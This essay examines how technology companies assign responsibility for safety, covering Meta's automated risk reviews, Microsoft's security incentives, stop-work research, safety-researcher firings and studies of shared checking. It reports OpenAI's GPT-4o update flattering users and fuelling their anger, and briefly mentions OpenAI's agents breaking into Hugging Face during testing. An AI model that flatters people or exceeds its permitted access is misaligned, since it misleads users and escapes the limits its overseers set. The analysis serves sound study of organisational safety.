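The multitask model gives reason to worry about a change Meta made to its risk reviews in 2025. For years, Meta staff had checked new Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook features for threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or violent content. Product teams could not release an update to billions of users until these reviewers approved it. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these reviews.

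Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including ones that raise new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

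Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is "not what they are incentivized to prioritize". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive, speaking anonymously, expected the company to launch more products with less scrutiny, creating higher risks.

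Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. It also said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*. The documents seen by NPR make the claim about low-risk decisions less convincing, because they show Meta considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

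*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks of this kind. That may be true, but the incentive problem would remain even if the software were accurate, because the people who answer its questions want to launch. A truthful answer that leads to a human review could delay them by weeks. The audits would discourage convenient answers only if the penalty for failing one outweighed the time saved, and Meta's published reply did not mention any penalty.

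Meta also has a reasonable case. If a questionnaire takes twenty minutes instead of ten hours, it takes little time from feature work and largely removes the conflict in Dana's week. Reviewers who no longer handle routine changes can spend longer on difficult ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, but with human checks.

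NPR has good evidence of what Meta intended but weaker evidence of the effects. The documents came from inside the company, but Krieger had left three years earlier, and the rollout was still under way in May 2025. So the reporting can't show how many reviews Meta automates in 2026, or whether more harmful features have reached users. European users may have had more protection, because Meta announced internally that decisions about EU products and data would stay with its headquarters in Ireland.

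### Microsoft puts security into reviews and pay

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported on the Storm-0558 cyberattack of summer 2023. The board found that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul", as quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft had already launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and it expanded the initiative in May 2024.

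Microsoft announced the main changes in *Security above all else* (2024). Part of senior executives' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. New deputy chief information security officers would oversee the work jointly with engineering teams and report to senior leaders. Those leaders would review progress every week, and the board would review it every quarter. The company also told its staff that security came "over all other features", so they knew which task to do first when two competed for their time.

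When the first progress report came out later that year, Computer Weekly reported that every employee would commit to core security requirements and be accountable for them in performance reviews. By April 2025, each employee was defining a "Security Core Priority" for those reviews, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

Microsoft made security a shared duty, but it also kept its specialists and appointed specific people to oversee the work. In the example, this would be like giving Dana more credit for testing and giving Dana's bosses a financial reason to care about it.

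The latest figures are from July 2026. In *Securing our future* (2026), Microsoft reported that phishing-resistant sign-in protection covered 99.97 per cent of user-device pairs. The company had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused apps, and more than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed mandatory training. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress. Campus Technology counted 28 objectives in April 2025, so if the list is still that long, ten were further behind.

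Microsoft changed so much at once that it is hard to say how much of this is due to performance reviews and executive pay. By April 2025 it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to work on security full time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That much work would have completed many security tasks under almost any review system. But executives whose pay didn't depend on security might never have released so many engineers from other projects.

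Some of the progress also came too early for the new incentives to explain it. Microsoft had already removed 730,000 apps before it announced the pay changes in May 2024. If it counted apps the same way in 2026, more than half of the 1.4 million removals came before that announcement. Other gains depended little on anyone's motivation. Microsoft automatically switched on stronger sign-in checks across more than a million of its internal tenants (separate cloud environments), and automation now patches about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in containers (packages in which software runs).

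Executives' pay still depends on things other than security. The pay of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dipped to $90.6 million in 2026 on weaker Xbox revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*). The May 2024 announcement did not specify how much of an executive's pay would depend on security, and if the share is small, executives could easily put revenue first.

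All the July figures come from Microsoft, and they mostly count protections put in place rather than attacks prevented. Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, written for people who run Microsoft's systems, described pay and performance reviews as "supposed to be" tied to security and said it was difficult to judge from outside whether the initiative was working. The figures are reasonable evidence that a company can get countable security work done if it provides money, rules, specialists and rewards together. They don't show that telling every employee to care about security would have achieved much on its own.

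A frontier lab would find this harder to copy, because nobody can count the ways in which a new model might help a criminal. Much of Microsoft's list has a known right answer, such as a secure sign-in for every account, so a computer can count the failures. But a lab could count how many odd test results received a written explanation within five working days, and include that in the responsible managers' reviews. Dana's colleagues would then have had a reason to open the transcripts, but also a reason to write "scoring bug" and close the case, so somebody with no stake in the launch date would need to reread a sample of the explanations.

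## Who can stop a release and who answers afterwards

Rewards can motivate Dana's colleagues to read the transcripts, but they don't give anyone the power to delay the launch if the weakness is real. Many people may then know about a danger that none of them can act on. If the model ships and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, dozens of people will have contributed to the release, and each may have contributed too little to deserve blame for all of the harm.

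### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

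Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, as well as safety tests that could block a launch but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version.

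Some of the expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call the problem sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

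Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain this decision well. Unlike the readers of Dana's channel, the testers reported what they thought of the model, and OpenAI weighed their view before launching. But the testers could only comment, and the launch process didn't treat their kind of evidence as a reason to stop, whereas a failed safety test could have blocked the release.

OpenAI promised to start treating problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem came from indirect measures or testers' impressions. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let some users try certain updates early.

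These changes deal with what counts as evidence. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not identify who had decided to launch, or who would decide next time whether a tester's unease was serious enough. If the people who want to launch still make that judgement, a tester with the same unease could get the same answer.

Giving every tester a veto could block many harmless updates. Suppose ten testers each wrongly object to 5 per cent of harmless updates, independently of one another. Together they would block 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, of those updates. If all sixty readers of Dana's channel had a veto and each wrongly objected to only 1 per cent, they would block about 45 per cent.

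A temporary hold is less disruptive than a veto. Any tester could pause a release for a day, until someone with authority over the launch had reviewed the evidence and written down a reason for going ahead. Ten nervous testers would then delay 40 per cent of harmless updates by a day instead of blocking them permanently. The case for a hold is even stronger when a company can't undo a release. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, but a company can't recover copies of a model that people have downloaded.

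### Workers who may stop a job

Many companies in dangerous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. Managers often assume this right is hard to use, so they train workers to be assertive or ask them to sign pledges.

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018). They concluded that stopping an unsafe task depends on procedures, technical conditions and other people as well as the worker's willingness. Fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, a lack of credibility or worry about their jobs could deter workers from stopping. Support from managers and teammates helped, as did a written policy, which workers could cite as their reason.

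Dana could face most of these obstacles. The head of product may think the 11 bad runs are harmless and may not have heard of Dana. A sentence in the staff handbook giving her the right to pause a launch would help a little, but she would still have to use that right against someone with more standing.

The focus groups help explain why workers might hesitate to stop work, but they don't measure how often workers hesitate. David Provan, one of the researchers, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team had never observed anyone deciding to stop.

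His guest, Jop Havinga, had spent three months observing work at a water company and had found that its repair crews stopped jobs all the time. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) covers the days he rode along with six of the crews. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job, because they lacked the right tools, needed more people, would run out of time before their shift ended or would have to cut off customers' water around dinner time. They didn't need to convince anybody, and most saw handing over a job as part of doing it well, not as a safety decision.

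Havinga defined stopping broadly, as any case where a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the planned time with its usual members. A plumber who passed on a long repair at the end of a shift counts. He accepted on the podcast that some decisions to stop are very hard, and suggested that companies could avoid many of them by organising work differently.

The water crews readily used their right to stop when somebody else could finish the job, so it is too simple to claim that workers rarely use such a right. They were more inclined to carry on when customers had no water, when they had already dug a hole, or when no replacement crew was available for an urgent repair. A model launch resembles these harder cases because the company has one model and may already have announced the date.

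A lab could make stopping easier by splitting up its releases. If it shipped support for long files separately, Dana could ask to move that feature to next month's release while everything else went out on time. That would be easier for her to ask for, and for the head of product to accept, than stopping the launch.

Havinga saw only one crew stop because of a checklist requirement, for a job beside a railway that needed an observer from the rail company. All but one of the crews said that their checklists that day included something impossible. Some ticked the impossible items, while others left them blank or put a cross. They saw no point in stopping, since the next crew would face the same item. If a launch checklist contains a requirement that no model can meet, a lab should expect its staff to treat it the same way.

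Havinga and colleagues also point out that a stop-work policy can oblige workers to stop work, which lets the company hold them accountable after an accident. A lab might announce that anyone can pause a launch and then, when something goes wrong, ask sixty people why they didn't. If everyone knows that pausing a launch would ruin an engineer's prospects, the policy exposes her to blame without giving her any authority she can use.

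### Ethics staff who had to ask

Specialists can lack authority too. For a 2023 study, Sanna Ali of Stanford University and three colleagues interviewed 25 technology employees, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, at companies with 6,000 to several hundred thousand staff. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), senior leaders had published principles, but product teams largely decided for themselves whether to apply them. Ethics staff had to persuade product managers one at a time.

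Some product teams refused to work with ethics staff, who had no power to insist on a review. Others invited them so close to a launch that there was time for only a few of the changes they wanted. Sometimes ethics staff asked for a delay to fix a problem, and the manager in charge refused. Ali said that someone with more authority only had to speak up, but that this wasn't happening because "all of the incentives are around launching the product immediately".

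These interviews suggest that creating a safety team isn't enough to answer the critics of a shared duty. Such a team has a clear responsibility, and nobody on it is waiting for a colleague to act, but it still can't stop a launch. However, the managers might have given other reasons for their refusals, and we can't tell from 25 interviews how often an ethics team asked for a delay and got one.

Some companies had a more formal process, in which the product team filled in an impact assessment early on and the ethics team reviewed it. If the product was for a sensitive use, such as bail or sentencing decisions, and could treat some groups unfairly, ethics staff took part in its development from start to finish. Ali preferred this process because ethics staff wouldn't have to keep persuading people that their work mattered, but she warned that product teams might meet the easy requirements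 and ignore the difficult ones. Some interviewees suggested bonuses for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. A bonus for cancelling a product would be unusual, since most performance reviews reward people for what they ship.

### When speaking up may cost someone a job

A right to raise concerns is worth little to someone who expects to lose her job for using it. In the volunteer's dilemma, the more each person stands to lose by acting, the more likely it is that everyone stays passive. Nobody acts if that loss exceeds the benefit, as it easily could when somebody's career is at stake.

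Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose the violations or connect the firings with METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising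 concerns." OpenAI also said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on.

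Each also reported a more specific reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and IT had not removed it after she asked. The researchers wrote that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

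The published evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab has good reasons to control information about unreleased models and security weaknesses, and may have legal reasons not to publish what it knows about former staff. But if Korbak's account is accurate, those reasons don't explain why the lab would put nothing in writing for Korbak himself.

The dismissals can also discourage other staff, even if OpenAI is right on every point. Suppose one of Korbak's former colleagues has to answer a question from METR. She can't tell whether he broke a clear rule or did his job in a way the company later disliked, so the safest course is to say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Employees would then know what they could share, and OpenAI could point to a published rule if it fired someone.

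The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four outside organisations OpenAI admitted in November. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until independent oversight existed.

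After a similar dispute at xAI, Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim had joined xAI in 2024 and soon held a leadership post. He says he repeatedly complained that the company neglected safety, especially in Grok. In his account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who supervised Kim, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

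xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), so only Kim's side was public when the story appeared. If his account is true, xAI had a chief executive who wanted safety testing and an engineer who wanted to provide it, and a manager between them could still prevent it. Telling everyone that safety is their job would not have removed that obstacle. A route to the company's leaders that bypassed Ba might have.

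The United Steelworkers union (USW 2022) advises workers to use stop-work authority as a group, because employers are much less likely to retaliate against people who act together. A union has an interest in recommending this, but it is plausible that a company can replace one troublesome engineer more easily than forty. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, 394 of them at OpenAI, signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Dana has nine days, so she may not have time to organise a petition.

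The researchers sent the OpenAI letter to the groups that oversee safety at the company, which suggests another kind of protection. Such a group could review the dismissal of any safety employee before it took effect, see the evidence in confidence, and tell staff whether it supported the stated reason. This would protect OpenAI's secrets without making employees rely on their managers' word.

### The problem of many hands

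Once harm has happened, people want to know who should answer for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson explained why this can be difficult in a 1980 article, "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands", which gave the problem its usual name. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

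Thompson criticised two common answers. One is to blame whoever is at the top, which is simple but often unfair, because a minister may have had no way of knowing what a department was doing. It also excuses subordinates who had real choices. The other is to blame the whole group, which can make a junior clerk as guilty as the minister, or leave nobody in particular to blame. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether they had a valid excuse, such as compulsion or ignorance that was not their own fault. The fact that others also contributed is not in itself an excuse.

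In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society". One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had faults, the designers had removed hardware locks that might have prevented the overdoses, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that the machine was at fault. Many people contributed to the deaths and injuries, and it was hard to find one person who had both caused them and made the decisions that led to them.

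Nissenbaum described three further obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody seems to be at fault for any particular one. They also blame the computer. Software companies claim ownership of their programs but disclaim liability for the damage the programs do. All three obstacles apply to AI, perhaps more strongly. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but an account that mentions only the agents leaves out the people who let the tests resume after the first warning signs.

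Thompson's approach assigns responsibility fairly clearly in Dana's case. Dana can be asked why she didn't follow up on the result after posting it, and the test's writer can be asked why he left the transcripts to another team. The product manager assumed that somebody was handling the matter and never checked. None of them has to answer for the whole break-in. The lab's leaders have to answer for designing a launch process in which a failed safety test could go unexplained for nine days without stopping anything. They could have known the process allowed this without knowing about this particular result.

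Under this reply, the total blame does not always match the harm. Each engineer may have made a small and understandable mistake, and the leaders may have copied a launch process that had worked well elsewhere, but a hospital would still have lost its network. Nissenbaum therefore favoured strict liability for some software, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody was careless. Strict liability compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to be careful, but it doesn't establish which employees should have acted differently.

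Identifying the responsible company doesn't guarantee an answer from it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. Only 48 cases (5 per cent) had a recorded response, which could be as little as a public acknowledgement by a company or another party. Many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a large technology company had both built and operated the system. Demand for a response and for new laws was greatest after cases with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes.

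The database has large gaps because its editors began labelling responses only in 2023 and it relies on people choosing to submit cases. The study is about whole companies, so it can't show whether naming an individual inside one makes a difference. But it counts against the assumption that accountability follows once everybody knows whose system caused the harm. Somebody must also be able to demand an explanation and impose a penalty if none comes. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI did better than most companies by publishing a detailed account within a week and admitting a mistake, but no individual publicly answered for the decision.

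### Five teams that each accept 2 per cent

Several teams can also together create a risk that none of them chose. Suppose that Dana's lab won't release a model with more than a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. That limit is far too high for a real lab, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Five teams work on the release. Each estimates that its own part has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious failure, and approves it because that is below the limit.

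Each part has a 98 per cent chance of causing no serious failure. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five parts are safe is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4 per cent. The chance of at least one serious failure is therefore

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

That is almost twice the limit, although no single team exceeded it. The total had already reached 5.9 per cent with the third team. To keep the total within the limit, each of the five teams could accept at most about 1.02 per cent.

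The risks may not be independent. All five teams might rely on the same monitoring software, so that all five parts fail when it does. If every failure has this one cause, the chance of a serious failure is only 2 per cent, and the release is within the limit. If no two parts ever fail at once, the chances add up to 10 per cent. As long as each team's 2 per cent is correct, the total must lie between these two figures.

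A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose the monitoring software has a 1 per cent chance of failing and bringing down all five parts. Each part must then have about a 1.01 per cent chance of failing for reasons of its own, so that its overall risk is still 2 per cent. The chance of at least one serious failure is

1 − 0.99 × 0.9899^5 = 5.9%

The release is still over the limit. A shared cause makes it less likely that at least one part fails, but much more likely that all five fail together. With independent risks, all five would fail together in about three releases in a billion. With the shared software, they would do so in about one release in a hundred.

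| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one serious failure | Chance that all five parts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One shared cause for every failure | 2% | 2% |
| Shared software, plus separate causes | 5.9% | About 1% |
| Independent | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
| Never at the same time | 10% | 0 |
| Independent, but each risk doubles when the parts are combined | 18.5% | About 1 in 10 million |

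In the last row, the teams' estimates hold only for parts tested separately. Combining the parts raises each risk from 2 to 4 per cent and the total to 18.5 per cent. Something similar happened with GPT-4o when OpenAI combined several changes to the model, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, an effect that separate teams could miss even if each tested its own change perfectly.

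No single team can fix this. The team that approves its part last isn't more to blame than the others, and it may not know their figures. Even if all five knew the total was too high, each would prefer the others to reduce their risks, since reducing its own means extra work or a weaker product. The lab could ask every team to reduce its risk to 1.02 per cent. It could also let a team with a particularly difficult problem stay at 3 per cent if the other four each got down to about half of one per cent. Somebody has to choose between these options and make the teams accept the choice.

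That person needs to see all the estimates, know which parts rely on the same software or data, and have the finished model tested as a whole. They also need the authority to send a part back or delay the release. OpenAI's change to Preparedness matters because it is unclear whether anyone there still has time to look at all the catastrophic risks together.

The person responsible for the total risk would often have to work with poor estimates, because nobody can measure a 2 per cent chance of an unprecedented accident very accurately and the teams that supply the estimates usually want to launch. But even a rough total can show that five risks, each acceptable alone, together make a release unacceptable. It also makes Thompson's questions easier to answer after an accident, because each team can answer for its own estimate and one person can answer for having accepted the total.

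## How a separate safety team lets others stop looking

Whoever assesses the overall risk of a release relies on each team to know what could go wrong with its own part. Defenders of a shared duty argue that a separate safety team makes other teams worse at this, because even diligent people take less care over work they expect a specialist to check.

Suppose Dana's lab hires five safety researchers, and her manager sensibly removes safety testing from her duties. A year later she has forgotten how the tests work, and the newer engineers in her group have never run one. None of them thinks to tell the safety team that the model can now read long files. Nobody has broken a rule, and everyone can still truthfully say that the lab tests its models for safety.

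The defenders are right only if the engineers take less care once the specialists arrive and the specialists cannot make up for it. If the five researchers test the model better than Dana did, giving up the work was ordinary division of labour, like leaving the accounts to an accountant.

### Product managers who trusted other teams

Product managers decide what a product should do and help decide when it ships, so they are well placed to ask whether anyone has checked it. For *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed about 300 people in product roles. Some interviewees, usually at larger companies with many specialised teams, had done little about the risks of generative AI because they believed a responsible-AI or compliance team was handling them. One said that a product needed approval from so many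 teams that "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this", though he admitted this might be a cop-out.

It is unclear how many product managers think like Peter. The abstract includes diffused responsibility in what most respondents reported, but the findings attribute it only to "some participants". The survey did not list trust in other teams among the difficulties people could tick. Seventeen per cent ticked the closest option, not knowing what was expected of them or how the subject related to their role. By contrast, 77 per cent said it was unclear what responsible use looked like, and only 19 per cent had clear incentives for it. A product manager who does nothing may therefore be relying on another team, or may not know what to do.

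The survey also found that product managers were more likely to take each of eight precautions, from protecting private data to attacking a system to find its weaknesses, if their company had principles or policies on responsible AI. We would expect the opposite if formal arrangements generally made people stop caring. However, this finding is about policies rather than safety teams, and companies whose staff already care may be more likely to write policies.

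Smith and colleagues attribute the offloading to companies creating specialist roles without telling everyone else what is still expected of them. A company could fix that without closing the specialist team. Even a small prompt may help, since Peter said reading the interview questions in advance had encouraged him to look into the subject. The researchers also noticed that people pass the duty upwards. Engineers may think product managers decide about ethics, while product managers think senior managers do. This can happen in a company that has never had a safety team.

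*I Don't Use AI for Everything* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar answers from software developers. Of 19 developers, 11 thought that managing the security and privacy risks of AI tools was the company's job, and four wanted a specialist team to do it. One said that when the company takes responsibility for these risks, "I don't feel as concerned about their existence." This describes offloading well, but the attitude may be reasonable if the company has dealt with the risks. The researchers used their own contacts to recruit the developers, who were talking about dangers such as leaking source code to a chatbot.

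Some engineers may never have thought the risks were their responsibility. Erin Cech, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, surveyed practising engineers about bias in technology, such as face recognition that works less well on some skin tones. Vinson's *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?* reports that about a third of them did not believe technology could be biased at all. Engineers who strongly separated technical work from social and political concerns were less likely to recognise bias or to regard it as part of their job. Closing a specialist team would not make engineers start looking for a hazard they don't believe in, because they were not leaving it to that team in the first place.

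Another finding by Cech and her colleague Cynthia Finelli better supports the defenders. Engineers were more likely to recognise duties to the public later in their careers if they had learned about ethics in their core engineering courses instead of in separate electives or workplace training. Teaching a subject separately may lead people to think it is separate from their work, and a separate safety department might do the same. But Cech and Finelli studied courses, so applying their finding to departments is a guess.

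### Two people watching the same machine

People tend to put in less effort when others share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, traces this research back to a 1913 rope-pulling study, in which pairs pulled 7 per cent less than the sum of what their members could pull alone, and groups of eight pulled 51 per cent less. A later experiment found that people also pulled less hard when they were alone and only believed that others were pulling with them, which suggests that the loss wasn't only due to group members pulling at different moments.

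Researchers in Berlin tested whether the same thing happens when people supervise machines. In their simulation of a chemical plant's control room, an automated system diagnoses the state of each reaction chamber and proposes an action. Participants can accept the diagnosis or click to see the raw data behind it, and they have two other jobs to do at the same time. Domeinski and colleagues found in 2007 that people checked the system less often if they believed a crewmate was checking it too. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) found the same with 46 participants, and also found that those with a crewmate were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

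But two people who each check less may still check more between them. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) compared 36 people on 144 diagnoses. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 and those with a partner checked 85, but each pair covered 125 between them. If both partners had worked as hard as someone alone and had chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137, so leaving checks to each other removed roughly half the benefit of the second person. The pairs' lead of 13 checks over people working alone was not statistically significant. The lead was clear early in the session, but it almost disappeared as people working alone began to check more and those with partners slightly less.

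People working with partners said they felt as motivated as people working alone, so a staff survey is probably as bad at detecting offloading as it is at detecting the bystander effect.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports a more serious loss. People who shared the monitoring found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and even the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals. Manzey and colleagues had also found that individual feedback reduced the effect.

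The partners in these experiments had the same task at the same time, which is closer to sixty engineers sharing a duty than to engineers with a separate safety team. So the results are at least as useful to critics of a shared duty as to its defenders.

### When one person checks after another

A safety team usually works on something that other people have already built. Researchers have studied this sequential arrangement less than simultaneous work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that in most of the few experiments on human checkers, two people worked at the same time.

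In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Half saw boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the faults. The robot was right for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five faults in the last. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area of it with the mouse and felt equally responsible. The researchers suspect that students who followed the robot looked at the faults without taking them in. If so, a lab can't rule out that its engineers are relying on the safety team to catch problems just by recording how many hours they spend on testing.

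The robot still greatly improved the inspection overall. It marked 91 of the 96 faults, so a student who kept its correct marks and found 3.3 of the other five would finish with about 94. Students working alone found about 77, or 80 per cent. That gain far exceeds the one fault lost to reduced attention, but the researchers had decided in advance how accurate the robot would be.

A human check can have the same effect on the person who comes next. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less and missed more of the remaining faults than someone working alone.

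In all these cases, the later person relied on the earlier one. The defenders are worried about the reverse, an engineer who builds carelessly because a safety team will look at the result. Bertović tested something close to this by asking people with training in materials inspection to find defects in images of components for storing spent nuclear fuel. Those who believed somebody would inspect the same images after them worked as hard as those who thought nobody else would. In another experiment, people who thought they were checking the work of a more experienced inspector did better, though she had expected them to do worse. The two experiments had 84 participants, most of them trainees, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, there is less experimental evidence that builders get careless than that checkers do.

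An older study suggests the opposite. In 1997, Conte and Jacobs had people check transcripts for 12 errors, either alone or with a colleague or computer checking before or after them. Bertović reports that people who shared the task made more mistakes than people working alone, but left less of the work to the other checker when the researchers could identify each person's contribution.

How carefully people check also depends on what they believe about the other checker. In a 2011 study by Marold, participants who thought their partner might be slacking worked harder to make up for it. If everyone at a company knew that its safety department had no power, as Musk said of "fake" departments, they would have little reason to rely on it. A weak team the engineers trust is more dangerous, because they stop doing their own checks and get little protection from the team's.

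### Checking medicines twice

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, such as strong painkillers or drugs for children, before a patient receives them. In a trial on Australian wards for elderly patients, published in 1992, Kruse and colleagues recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse gave the medicines and 2.12 when two did. The error rate was more than a quarter lower with two nurses, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 doses.

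Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. When two nurses checked together, 100 per cent noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54 per cent when a nurse checked alone. Pairs were also better at spotting a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, but only 33 per cent of them caught it, compared with 9 per cent of nurses checking alone.

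Results from ordinary wards have been less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed some kind of double check on almost all of them, but only 36 of the checks (1 per cent) were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the expected dose. Where the rules required a double check, doses that got one were no less likely to contain an error than doses that did not. Where nurses chose to double-check a dose voluntarily, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for.

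Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking and concluded there was too little evidence to say whether it reduces errors. The hospital studies don't show that the first nurse takes less care, since a second check could also add little because the second nurse simply accepts what the first one says.

The same could easily happen at a lab. If Dana writes "11 failures, probably a scoring bug" at the top of her report, the safety researcher may start by looking for the bug. The check would be more independent if the researcher read a sample of transcripts before seeing her explanation.

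### Deming's inspectors and Yahoo's testers

Deming made the defenders' argument about factories in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), where he told managers to stop depending on mass inspection and build quality into the product from the start. He was particularly scornful of having two inspectors check everything, because each relies on the other. His objection, "Divided responsibility means that nobody is responsible," could also apply to making safety a shared duty.

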